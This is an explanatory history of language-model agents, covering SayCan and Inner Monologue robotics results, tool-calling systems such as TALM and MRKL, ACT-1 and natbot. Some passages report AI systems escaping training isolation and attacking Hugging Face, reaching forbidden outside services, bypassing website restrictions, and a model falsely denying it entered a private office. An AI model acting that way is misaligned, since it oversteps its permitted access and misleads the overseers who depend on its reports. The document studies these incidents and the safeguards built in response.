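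This is close to what the WebGPT paper proposed in 2021, with the burden of proof now on whoever wants to connect a model during training. OpenAI tightened its rules only after models had escaped. It went further in a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power.

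The July incident fits parts of both positions. OpenAI had meant the model to be offline. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists other mitigating factors: the model was taking a test of hacking ability, OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and the test environment may have been badly set up. Still, OpenAI confirmed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

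According to the commentary, training on tasks such as coding and hacking gives models goals based on succeeding at the task, which they may then pursue in ways their developers did not intend. If that is right, Habryka had good reason to worry about training that rewards agency. But a model can pick up such goals from exercises on an isolated computer, so keeping it off the web during training limits the damage it can do but does not stop it from developing them.

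Christiano's warning about isolation also looks more justified after July, when a capable model got past its isolation. He had used the warning to argue that denying web access was hardly worth the drawbacks, but OpenAI strengthened the isolation instead. According to IANS, it now requires that the limits on an agent's access withstand sustained and sophisticated attempts by the agent to get around them. In 2021 the researchers had relied on a short list of commands and on WebGPT being far too weak to escape it.

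The September episode is closer to what Habryka had described. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's November document, reports that an agent on a training task that involved search sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. A task that rewards finding information also rewards finding it in forbidden places, unless the training penalises that.

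Hilton could cite the same episode as a problem that was found before it did serious harm. OpenAI found the fault, added safeguards and searched its systems for others, which turned up previously unknown software vulnerabilities. But by 2026 the stakes were no longer as low as he had hoped. Neither incident shows how much live access itself adds to the risk, because measuring that would require comparing similar models trained with and without it.

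Anthropic encountered the kind of action that the WebGPT paper had used as its example. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company's model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. In response, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a narrower step than OpenAI's because it applies to how the company tests its models, not how it trains them.

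OpenAI's rule also has limits. Once a model passes a safety review and employees start using it for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞, and then relies more on the model's alignment, automatic filters and monitoring. The same document states that, given the current state of research, alignment alone cannot be counted on to prevent harm. Christiano had advised against building the model in that situation.

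## SayCan and Inner Monologue: language models directing robots (2022)

WebGPT's wrapper needed little translation because a search engine accepts text, but a robot needs motor commands. Training on thousands of recipes also gives a language model no information about whether a particular fridge contains milk. Several projects in 2022 tried to solve these problems without changing the language model's weights. The earliest, from January, used a simulated house to test whether a language model could already produce usable plans for chores.

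### Household plans from GPT-3 and Codex

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to plan chores such as "make breakfast". "Zero-shot" here means that the models had no training on the task, though the prompt did include one example, a chore with its numbered steps, before the name of the new chore.

The plans were for VirtualHome, a simulator in which a character performs 42 kinds of action, such as walking and opening things. Combined with the objects in the house, these make 47,522 allowed steps. The researchers tested 88 chores and measured the plans' executability and correctness. Executability is whether the simulator can interpret the steps and carry them out in order, which includes opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Correctness is whether the plan would complete the chore, in the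 judgment of ten annotators per plan. A plan to wander around the house is executable but useless, and a sensible note written for another person may be correct even if the simulator can't interpret it.

| Source of the plans | Executable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 39% | 29% |
| Codex, 12 billion weights | 18% | 65% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 8% | 78% |
| Codex, steps mapped to allowed actions | 79% | 55% |
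| GPT-3, steps mapped to allowed actions | 73% | 66% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

The largest model wrote the most sensible plans, but the simulator could run very few of them. GPT-2's 39% executability rate is misleading because most of the small models' executable plans just repeated the worked example, which was for a different chore. GPT-3's plans averaged nearly ten steps, against about four for GPT-2, and were worded more freely. A person would understand a step like "microwave the chocolate milk", but VirtualHome had no matching action or object.

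GPT-3's lead over people in correctness is weak evidence that it plans better. The people wrote their plans in a graphical editor that offered only the simulator's actions, and some chores needed others. The standard errors were also 5 to 6 percentage points.

To make the plans executable, Huang and colleagues added a second, smaller language model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, with similar lists for phrases of similar meaning. The wrapper compared each step that GPT-3 proposed with all the allowed steps and chose the one with the highest score:

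score(allowed step) = similarity(proposed step, allowed step) + β × (average log-probability of the proposed step's tokens)

The number β sets how much weight GPT-3's own confidence gets. In this way, "open TV" could become "switch on TV". The wrapper then replaced GPT-3's wording in the prompt with the allowed step, so that later steps followed from an action the simulator could perform. It also picked a worked example similar to the new chore, such as shaving when the request was to apply lotion.

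For GPT-3, these changes together raised executability from 8% to 73%, but correctness fell from 78% to 66%. The mapping mattered most, since executability was only 36% without it. Some of the loss in correctness came from steps that combined several actions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and so matched no single allowed step. Other plans stopped early because no allowed step was close enough. The size of the loss is uncertain because the standard errors were 6 to 8 points.

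The planner had no information about the room and received no results from its actions, so it would have produced the same plan for fetching milk even if the fridge had been empty.

### SayCan's rule

The same problem is worse for a physical robot, which can do far less than a person. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking a language model how a robot would bring someone an apple. The model might suggest going to a nearby store to buy one. Google's robotics researchers and the robot maker Everyday Robots introduced the paper's system, SayCan, in April 2022, using FLAN, a Google language model with 137 billion weights. The figures below come from the paper's second version, which added results with Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights.

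SayCan starts from a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The wrapper has the language model calculate how probable each description is as a continuation of the prompt, rather than write the next step itself. This limits the candidates to skills the robot has. A listed skill may still be impossible at the moment, for example if there is no sponge within reach, so SayCan also estimates each skill's affordance, the probability that it will succeed if the robot starts it now.

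The rule for combining the two follows from a short calculation. A skill either succeeds or fails, so the probability that it makes progress on the instruction is:

P(progress) = P(success) × P(progress | success) + P(failure) × P(progress | failure)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second half. They also take the language model's probability for the description as a measure of how likely the skill is to help if it succeeds. This leaves:

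score(skill) = affordance(skill, present situation) × P(description | instruction and steps so far)

The robot carries out the skill with the highest score. Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" With numbers invented for this example, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.40 and "find a sponge" 0.30. But the robot is nowhere near a sponge, so the affordance of picking one up is 0.10, while that of finding one is 0.90. The products are 0.04 and 0.27, so the robot goes to find a sponge.

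The wrapper then adds "find a sponge" to the prompt as the first step and repeats the calculation. The camera now shows a sponge, so the affordance of picking it up might be 0.80, and that skill gets the highest score. The loop ends when "done" scores highest. For a similar request, the real system found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the person and stopped.

SayCan gave a language model a list of possible actions and a score for each, as in Karnofsky's imagined tool, but the robot carried out the highest-scoring action without asking for human approval.

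The second assumption is weaker, because a phrase's probability depends on its wording as well as its usefulness. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling, or "a" in place of "an", could distort a skill's score, and that too many examples about apples in the prompt could distort the scores of skills involving apples. In a text-only simulation with 50 instructions, SayCan planned correctly and stopped at the right point 88% of the time with the final prompt, which had 17 worked examples, and 10% of the time with no examples. Without examples, it still planned correctly about half the time when the test did not require it to stop, so the examples helped partly by showing when to stop.

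### Where the skills and affordances came from

If a robot receives a reward of 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it fails, its expected reward equals the probability of success, which is the skill's affordance. A network trained by reinforcement learning to predict the expected reward therefore also estimates the affordance. The researchers trained such a network in simulation, with images altered to resemble real ones.

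For the movements themselves, they used behaviour cloning, which worked better at that stage. People wearing virtual-reality headsets steered ten robots for 11 months and recorded 68,000 demonstrations, and the robots added 12,000 successful attempts of their own. Connecting the language model took much less work, requiring only a prompt and a multiplication.

Much of the affordance side was also simpler in practice than in theory. The main tests used the learned estimate only for picking things up. The researchers rescaled it so that a network output of 0.2 or less counted as impossible, 0.35 counted as 0.5, and 0.5 or more counted as certain. For moving around, the affordance depended on distance. The system already had the objects' locations, so "find a sponge" meant driving to known coordinates. Putting something down always had an affordance of 1, and ending the plan always had 0.1.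 Another rule blocked skills the robot had already completed.

A good part of SayCan's grounding, its connection to the actual surroundings, was information that people had supplied about one kitchen. This is not a flaw in the rule, which accepts an affordance from any source.

### A hundred and one instructions

The researchers tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a real office kitchen and a mock kitchen where the robots had learned their skills. The instructions ranged from "Let go of the coke can" to requests that needed ten or more skills. Three people judged whether the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction, and three judged from video whether the robot had done so. In both cases, success required a yes from at least two of the three.

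| System | Planned correctly | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan with PaLM, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan with PaLM, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| SayCan with FLAN, mock kitchen | 70% | 61% |
| PaLM's scores without affordances | 67% | not tested |
| PaLM's free text mapped to the nearest skill | 74% | not tested |
| No planner, instruction given straight to the skill network | not tested | 0% |
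| No planner, instruction matched to the nearest known command | not tested | 9% |

Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected planning but lowered the execution rate by 14 percentage points, so the robot's movements transferred less well than the language model's choices. On the 15 longest tasks, SayCan planned 73% correctly and executed 47% in each kitchen. Errors accumulate over many steps, and most failures on these tasks occurred because the language model ended the plan too soon, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects.

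The scores of 0% and 9% without a language model are unsurprising, because the skill network had trained only on short commands for single skills, not on requests like "I just worked out, can you bring me a drink and a snack to ..." The comparison shows that something had to break the request into steps, but it did not test PaLM against other planning software, which roboticists had been building for fifty years.

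Adding affordances to PaLM's scores roughly halved the rate of planning errors, from 33% to 16%. Ahn and colleagues wrote in their introduction that affordances "nearly doubles the performance" over versions without them, but the gain in their overall results was smaller. SayCan planned 84% of instructions correctly, compared with 67% for PaLM's scores alone and 74% for the mapped free text. The best evidence for affordances comes from 11 instructions whose right answer depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it was already holding the can. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% for PaLM's scores alone and 36% for the mapped free text. The sample is small, but the gain was largest on the instructions where affordances should help most.

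The researchers were most interested in the comparison between PaLM and FLAN. They described it as the first time an improvement in language models had produced a similar improvement in robotics, and wrote that PaLM cut errors in half. Planning errors did fall by about half, from 30% to 16%, but execution failures fell only by a third, from 39% to 26%. PaLM also differed from FLAN in size and training data. In a separate planning test, PaLM with 540 billion weights did only slightly better than a version with 62 billion, so size alone may not explain the gain. Still, with the same robot and skills, a better text predictor made the whole system more useful, which was significant for anyone who expected language models to keep improving.

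The researchers attributed 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. SayCan often failed on requests with negation, such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". The researchers partly fixed this with chain of thought, in which the model writes out some reasoning before it answers. When asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, PaLM first wrote an explanation for choosing lime soda. The wrapper added this explanation to the prompt before scoring the skills, and the resulting plan was to fetch a lime soda. Ahn and colleagues reported a few such successes but no success rate.

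New skills were easy to add to the planner but harder for the robot to carry out. When the researchers added opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

SayCan also had no good way to detect a failure. The camera images affected the affordances at each step, but the language model received no report of the outcome. If the sponge slipped out of the gripper, the prompt still listed "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, and the robot could go on to the delivery step without the sponge.

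### Inner Monologue: putting the results into the prompt

In July 2022, many of the same Google researchers tried to fix this in *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022). They described in text what had happened and added the description to the prompt before the language model chose its next step. Again they changed no weights in the language model. Wenlong Huang, the first author, had also led the VirtualHome study.

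The prompt could include several kinds of feedback. A success detector reported whether the last skill had worked. A scene description listed the objects present or, in one version, the parts of the goal that the robot had already achieved. The language model could also ask a person a question, and both the question and the answer went into the prompt. Much of the monologue therefore came from outside the model. ReAct, described below, later compared its own prompt with an imitation of this one.

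In one Inner Monologue example, the robot is told to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, and the model chooses a purple block that the researchers have deliberately made too heavy. The attempt fails, a person hints that the block is too heavy, and the model proposes to "find a lighter block". The robot then finishes the task. SayCan's prompt had no way to include the failure or the hint.

The largest set of tests used a simulated robot arm at a table with coloured blocks and bowls. The planner was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The researchers added random errors to the arm's movements and ran each task 50 times.

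| Task | Object list only | Objects and success reports | Objects and progress towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put blocks in matching bowls | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Put blocks in mismatched bowls | 62% | 76% | 86% |
| Stack all the blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Stack all the blocks at a given corner or side | 0% | 4% | 6% |

The prompt contained no worked examples of the two bowl tasks or of stacking at a given place. Feedback clearly helped with the bowls, where the right response to a failure is usually to try the same block again. The 6% success rate in the hardest stacking task represents three successes out of 50. A falling tower can undo several earlier steps, and feedback doesn't make an inaccurate arm more accurate. The feedback here came from scripts with direct access to the simulation, so it was more reliable than feedback from a camera would be.

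For comparison, the researchers used CLIPort, a network trained to move objects directly from an image and an instruction. It never succeeded at tasks it hadn't been trained on. On one it had, putting all the blocks in a named bowl, it succeeded 94% of the time when an outside program signaled when to stop, while the best language-model version succeeded 56% of the time. The language model transferred better to new requests, but a network trained on a specific task could still outperform it on that task.

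Results were similar in a smaller test on a real robot arm, which had to finish a stack of three blocks and sort food from bottles of condiments, with ten runs for each task. The system succeeded in 20% of the runs when it observed the table only once, at the start, partly because some objects were hidden behind others. Success rose to 45% with an updated object list, 40% with success reports alone, and 90% with both. The two signals solve different problems, since the object list shows when a block has come into view and the success reports show when the gripper has missed it.

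Finally, the researchers returned to SayCan's kitchen with PaLM and SayCan's affordances. In some trials, people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. In those trials, SayCan completed 12.5% of the simple handling tasks and none of the tasks that involved drawers or combined handling with driving around.

| Task under disturbance | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object descriptions |
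|---|---|---|---|
| Simple handling | 12.5% | 25% | 33% |
| Handling and driving | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers | 0% | 44% | 44% |

Without disturbance the gains were smaller. For example, success on simple handling rose from 50% to 75%. Across all trials, success rose from 31% to 60%.

In the kitchen, a learned classifier reported whether actions succeeded, but people described the objects. The improvement with drawers therefore came from automatic feedback alone, whereas the largest gain, from 25% to 75%, depended on a person describing the scene. The 120 trials were divided among three systems and six conditions, so each percentage is based on only a handful of attempts. The exact size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but its direction is believable because a system that cannot detect failure can hardly recover from it.

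Huang and colleagues also reported behaviour that the prompt contained no examples of. The planner switched tasks when a person changed the request halfway through, and went back when told to "finish the previous task". It followed an instruction in Chinese. When someone wrote "please stop", it chose "done". This is encouraging but cannot replace an off switch, because the robot stopped only if the language model predicted "done". The researchers warned that these abilities varied in consistency. In some runs the planner ignored the feedback and proposed skills for objects that were not there.

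### From choosing skills to moving the arm

SayCan and Inner Monologue left perception and movement to separate networks, which were connected to the language model only through text. Google's next systems combined some of these functions. PaLM-E, from March 2023, processed camera images and words in the same network, so the planner no longer needed a text description of the scene. In July 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 also produced movements. Its developers encoded each small motion of the arm as a short string of numbers and trained the model to output these strings as it did words. Robotics researchers now call such a system a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

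Google still used SayCan's division of labour in 2025. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) presented a model that plans a task, estimates progress and calls a separate VLA to carry out the movements. Fei Xia had worked on both SayCan and Inner Monologue. Google listed success detection among the specialities of the next version, ER 1.6, whereas Inner Monologue had needed a separate classifier for it.

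In July 2026 Google DeepMind released models that could control a humanoid's whole body. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, described most robots as still pre-programmed or steered by people for narrow, repetitive work. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that, by the company's own figures, its robots remained slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

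The next version came in November. In her announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Carolina Parada, another of SayCan's authors, called it the company's most capable VLA. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that an ER model kept track of the overall job while the 2.5 model moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the 96% covers or how fast the robot worked. One failure in 25 can still be too many on a production line.

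The new model made large gains in physical skills, which had been SayCan's weakest part. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

### General-purpose models take the controls

A second line of work has dropped the specialised robot model. Until recently this seemed unpromising. Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, though they could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller, an arrangement close to SayCan's.

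By late 2026, general-purpose models were controlling a simulated humanoid by writing and running code. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

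Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack. The old contrast between good planning and poor handling of objects is therefore still visible, although these models do far more of the handling themselves than PaLM did.

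Other tests also show that the general models have caught up quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. It also reports that robots remain slow and that the most capable systems cost the most. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared several ways of using GPT-6 Astra with a two-armed robot. When the model chose among preset motions from text descriptions, roughly as PaLM had done, it succeeded 25% of the time. When it steered the arms from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test, at about $5 an attempt. This was one company's trial on one robot, and the preset motions lacked SayCan's affordances, so it is not a fair test of SayCan's rule. But the results suggest that a fixed set of skills,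 which made a language model usable on a robot in 2022, can limit a much stronger model.

Inner Monologue's main finding has held up better. In October 2026 researchers took information away from the models in a simulated contest called RoboColiseum. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, removing reports of how far each movement had missed its target cut success from 90% to 80% and raised the average time from about 33 minutes to 58. One model placed a block in a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier steps, but in only two without the record. In both failures it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. A specialised robot model still beat all four general ones in the contest at complex handling, such as opening doors and pouring.

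SayCan began with the problem that a language model's sensible text may not fit the robot's actual situation, and better control has not removed that problem. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to expose failures, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of how often it would happen in a real home. Still, a model's good answers about what a robot should do are poor evidence of what the robot will do under its control.

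In 62 of 100 simulations, the larger model Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had, so some of the failures were more than mistakes of perception. Inner Monologue had relied on separate detectors and people to report what happened. When a model both steers the robot and reports what it did, someone needs an independent record to check the report.

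## Tool calls and software operation: from MRKL to ACT-1 (2022)

Connecting a language model to a calculator program or a database takes much less machinery than SayCan needed to turn sentences into movements, because these tools take in text and return text. Several groups did this in the first half of 2022, mostly to provide what language models lack, such as current information and reliable arithmetic. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers without a mistake but got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right.

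### How text becomes a tool call

To call a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, followed by a marker. When the software running the model detects the marker, it stops the model and passes the request to the tool. It then adds the tool's result to the text and lets the model continue.

*TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022), a paper from Google, gives the example of a pupil called Lily who scores 85, 88 and 95 in three tests and wants to know her average. The model writes the formula `Divide(Add(85, Add(88, 95)), 3)` and then the marker. The wrapper runs the formula through a calculator and pastes in the result, 89.3333333333, and the model finishes with "89.33". The model has to choose the right operations and round the result, but the calculator does the sums. The wrapper has to interrupt at the marker because the model would otherwise carry on writing and predict a plausible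 number.

The same mechanism works whatever the program does, so a wrapper that can send a formula to a calculator can also send a message to a mail server. Parisi and colleagues had such uses in mind, since they wrote of programs that "read or modify state", but the tools they tested only returned information. Whether such a system stays a tool in Karnofsky's sense therefore depends largely on which programs its developers connect to it.

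### Deciding when to call

Google's conversational model LaMDA, which had up to 137 billion weights, used the first word of its output to choose where the rest went. "TS" sent the text to a toolset and "User" sent it to the person (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). The toolset contained a calculator, a translator and a search system. The wrapper tried the text on all three and combined the results, so LaMDA did not choose between them. A tool that could not interpret the text returned nothing.

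LaMDA used the toolset to check a reply it had already drafted, in a short action loop where every action was a lookup. If the draft gave the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search returned 35, the model rewrote the sentence. It could also send more queries first, up to a fixed limit. In a chat about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft credited her with inspiring Joan Miró, though his career was nearly over before her first solo exhibitions. Two searches found no support for this, so the final reply dropped the claim and instead mentioned her background in Japanese flower arranging, with a link.

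Crowdworkers taught the model when to look things up by researching the claims in draft replies with the same toolset and correcting them, over 40,000 turns of conversation. After this fine-tuning, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world. Crowdworkers with the same kind of tools still did much better. Thoppilan and colleagues also report a "citation accuracy" of 65%, the share of replies needing a link that included one, but this does not measure whether the linked page supported the claim.

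The Israeli company AI21 Labs published *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) in May. In a MRKL (pronounced "miracle") system, a separate network called a router, rather than the main language model, decides where to send each question. It picks a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter, a company's database or a smaller language model. Questions that suit none of the modules go to the general-purpose model. Developers can add a module without disturbing the others, because only the router needs retraining.

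The paper leaves how the router picks a module for "a separate discussion" and gives no measurements of it. AI21 instead tested the next step, extracting the numbers and the operation from a question and passing them to the calculator. The researchers left the model's seven billion weights unchanged and trained only a short prefix to its input.

After training on 40 single-digit additions, the system answered every test addition correctly, up to nine digits. The paper compares this with GPT-3's scores of 25.5% on four-digit additions and 9.3% on five-digit ones. GPT-3 had to do the sum itself, while AI21's model only had to copy the numbers into a request. Avoiding the arithmetic is the reason to use a calculator, but the copying was easy enough that the same model also scored 100% with ten examples in its prompt and no training.

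Wording caused more trouble. A system trained on numbers written as digits got only 15.6% of problems right when the numbers were written as words, though training on words raised this to about 99%. A system trained on single operations did well on most two-step problems, but got only 1% right on questions like "what is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8". The calculator made no mistakes, so every wrong answer came from the system misreading the question and giving the calculator the wrong problem.

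TALM's model wrote the request and the marker itself, without a router, as in Lily's example. Parisi and colleagues contrasted this with SayCan, whose language model wrote no requests. Each TALM task involved a single call.

They also found a way to train the model with few human demonstrations. For general-knowledge questions, they began with 150 examples of tool use. The model then tried up to 600 different calls per question on questions with known answers. The researchers kept the attempts that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. They call this self-play, although there is no opponent, and describe it as a simple form of RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model could therefore find useful queries that nobody had demonstrated. The method requires answers that a program can check, which rules out long explanations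 like WebGPT's.

On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, a model with 220 million weights and a search tool outperformed one with 3 billion weights and no tool. But the search was unusually easy because the index held only the Wikipedia passages that contained answers to the collection's questions. It had none of the unreliable pages that had led WebGPT into errors. Parisi and colleagues also tried a public search engine and report one example, without a score, in which TALM's output explained what Wordle was, while the output of the model without tools described it as "a word generator".

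### A keyboard and a mouse

Tool calls suit programs that accept text requests, but people operate most everyday software by clicking and typing. In February 2022 a DeepMind team built an agent that did the same (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022, *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*). The agent was a new network, not one built from a trained language model. It took in a small image of the screen, the written instruction and the page's structure (a list of its buttons, boxes and text), and it could move the mouse, click, scroll and press keys.

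The test was MiniWoB++, a set of 104 small, automatically scored web tasks that range from clicking a button to booking a flight on a mock website. The researchers paid 77 people to record more than 2.4 million demonstrations, which took about 6,300 hours, or less than ten seconds each. WebGPT had used far fewer but much longer demonstrations.

The agent trained on behaviour cloning and RL at the same time, with equal weight on each. Its average score over all the tasks matched that of the human participants. The individual scores, in which 1 is perfect, varied much more:

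| Task | People | Agent | Agent with cloning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a button | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Forward an email | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Copy and paste, harder version | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Catch moving items | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Repeat a sequence of button presses | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Find and delete a file in a Unix terminal | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

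People probably did badly on the moving items because of network delay. The agent failed to repeat button sequences partly because it observed the screen only about twice a second and missed some presses. Humphreys and colleagues could not explain why the agent scored zero on the terminal task, since it managed other typing tasks. A command line had been one of the first things people connected to GPT-3, so the two approaches had nearly opposite strengths.

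RL mattered far more here than it had for WebGPT, whose best version used none. One likely reason is that MiniWoB++ checks each attempt exactly and within seconds, whereas WebGPT's reward model only estimated what contractors would prefer. The amount of human data also mattered, since the agent did no better with a thousandth of the demonstrations (about six hours' worth) than with RL alone.

The human-level average overstates how close the agent was to using ordinary software. Its score fell by 75% without a description of the page's structure, and many programs do not supply one. The tasks also came with a list of the strings the agent might need to type, so it did not have to compose any text. When the researchers removed this list, the agent learned to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the right box, which works only if the instruction already contains the text. The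 researchers acknowledged that MiniWoB++ avoids the problem of working out what a person wants, and pointed to GPT-3 and Codex as progress on it.

They were also stricter about internet access than OpenAI had been with WebGPT. They ran the browser in a sealed container and routed all its traffic through a server they controlled, so that neither the agent nor the people recording demonstrations could use it to attack other systems. This barely limited their work, because the tasks needed nothing from the live web.

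### ACT-1

The start-up Adept wanted to build an agent that could use real software. It launched publicly in April 2022 with about $65 million and a team of former DeepMind, Meta and Google researchers, according to The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input*. One founder, Ashish Vaswani, was the lead author of the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models.

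On 14 September 2022, Adept announced its first large model, the Action Transformer. *ACT-1* (2022) describes it as trained to use digital tools and connected to Chrome through an extension. At each step, the extension gave the model a custom "rendering" of the visible part of the page, which Adept had designed to work across websites. The model could scroll, and it could click or type into the interface elements on the page. Its available actions therefore changed with every page, unlike WebGPT's fixed commands or SayCan's fixed skills.

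Adept showed ACT-1 at work in a series of videos:

- It searched a property site for a house in Houston for a family of four, with a budget of $600,000.
- It carried out a task in Salesforce, a program for managing customers, from one sentence. Adept wrote that this would ordinarily take ten or more clicks.
- It worked in a spreadsheet and put the wrong formula in a new column, then corrected it after the user typed a hint.
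- It looked up the answer to a question on Wikipedia.
- It looked for a refrigerator under $1,000 on Craigslist and contacted the seller through Gmail.

The last example goes well beyond anything WebGPT could do, because it combines two services and sends a message to another person. But the videos are weak evidence of what ACT-1 could do reliably. Adept said it had sped them up, and it gave no success rates or number of attempts. A video shows that a system completed a task once, but not how often it succeeds. Adept also didn't disclose the model's size, its training data, or whether it had started from an existing language model.

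Adept called ACT-1 "highly coachable", and The Decoder took the spreadsheet video as a sign that the model learned from feedback. The video is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, in which the hint became part of the model's input and changed its next action without any lasting change to the model. A person's hint about a heavy block had worked in much the same way in Inner Monologue.

Adept acknowledged that such systems could cause harm through misuse or by acting against users' preferences. It planned to evaluate its models with large-scale human feedback and release them in stages. In the announcement, it also made bold predictions about how people would use computers within a few years.

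It also promised a much more detailed technical post. In the autumn of 2023, Adept documented different models more fully. Persimmon-8B was a language model, and Fuyu-8B took in both text and images, including screenshots. Reading screenshots directly reduces the need for a specially prepared version of each page.

Vaswani and another Adept co-founder, Niki Parmar, soon left to start a different company, Essential AI. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, along with other co-founders and some of the staff, and licensed the company's technology. Adept continued without them, focusing on agents for businesses. Luan went on to lead a new Amazon lab in San Francisco. In March 2025, two and a half years after the ACT-1 videos, the lab offered developers a version of Adept's original idea with Nova Act, a model and toolkit for building agents that operate a web browser.

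### natbot and LangChain

Two weeks after Adept's announcement, the programmer and investor Nat Friedman showed GPT-3 controlling a browser with a prompt (natfriedman, 2022). He wrote that he had spent a couple of days on it, and credited both Shameem's experiment and Adept's work. He called the result "quite flakey" and "just a toy".

He published the code as *natbot*. In the prompt, he told GPT-3 that it was controlling a browser and gave it commands to scroll, click on a numbered element, type into a box, or type and press Enter. He also included three worked examples, among them a search for a two-bedroom house in Anchorage and a restaurant booking. The wrapper reduced each page to its text, links, buttons and input boxes, added the objective, the address and the previous command, and sent it all to GPT-3 to get the next command. The version of natbot that LangChain later adopted cut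 each page off after 4,500 characters, whereas Shameem had split long pages among several prompts.

The model received only one past command and no saved quotations, so it had even less information than WebGPT. If natbot read a price on one page and moved to another, it no longer had access to the price. Friedman listed possible improvements, including a better prompt, a better way of turning pages into text, and a recorder for collecting human feedback. Adept and DeepMind had put their effort into training, which natbot did without.

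natbot also lacked WebGPT's restriction to reading. It could submit forms, which Nakano and colleagues had used as their example of a dangerous ability only nine months earlier. The example objective in LangChain's version is "Buy me a new hat", and its documentation warns that the browser can open local files and pages on a company's internal network. Websites had defences of their own. One person who tried natbot replied to Friedman that Walmart's site had blocked it as a bot in about five seconds, and asked how to make its actions look more human. Another suggested imitating the irregular way people move a cursor. The developer Simon Willison, who linked to the code the next day, called it an "extremely devious hack".

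Harrison Chase had met a few people at meetups who were writing such wrappers, and on 24 October 2022 he released LangChain, a free Python package that collected the wrappers' common parts. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (Chase, 2025), he recalled it as a side project of perhaps 800 lines, with no company behind it and "no grand plan".

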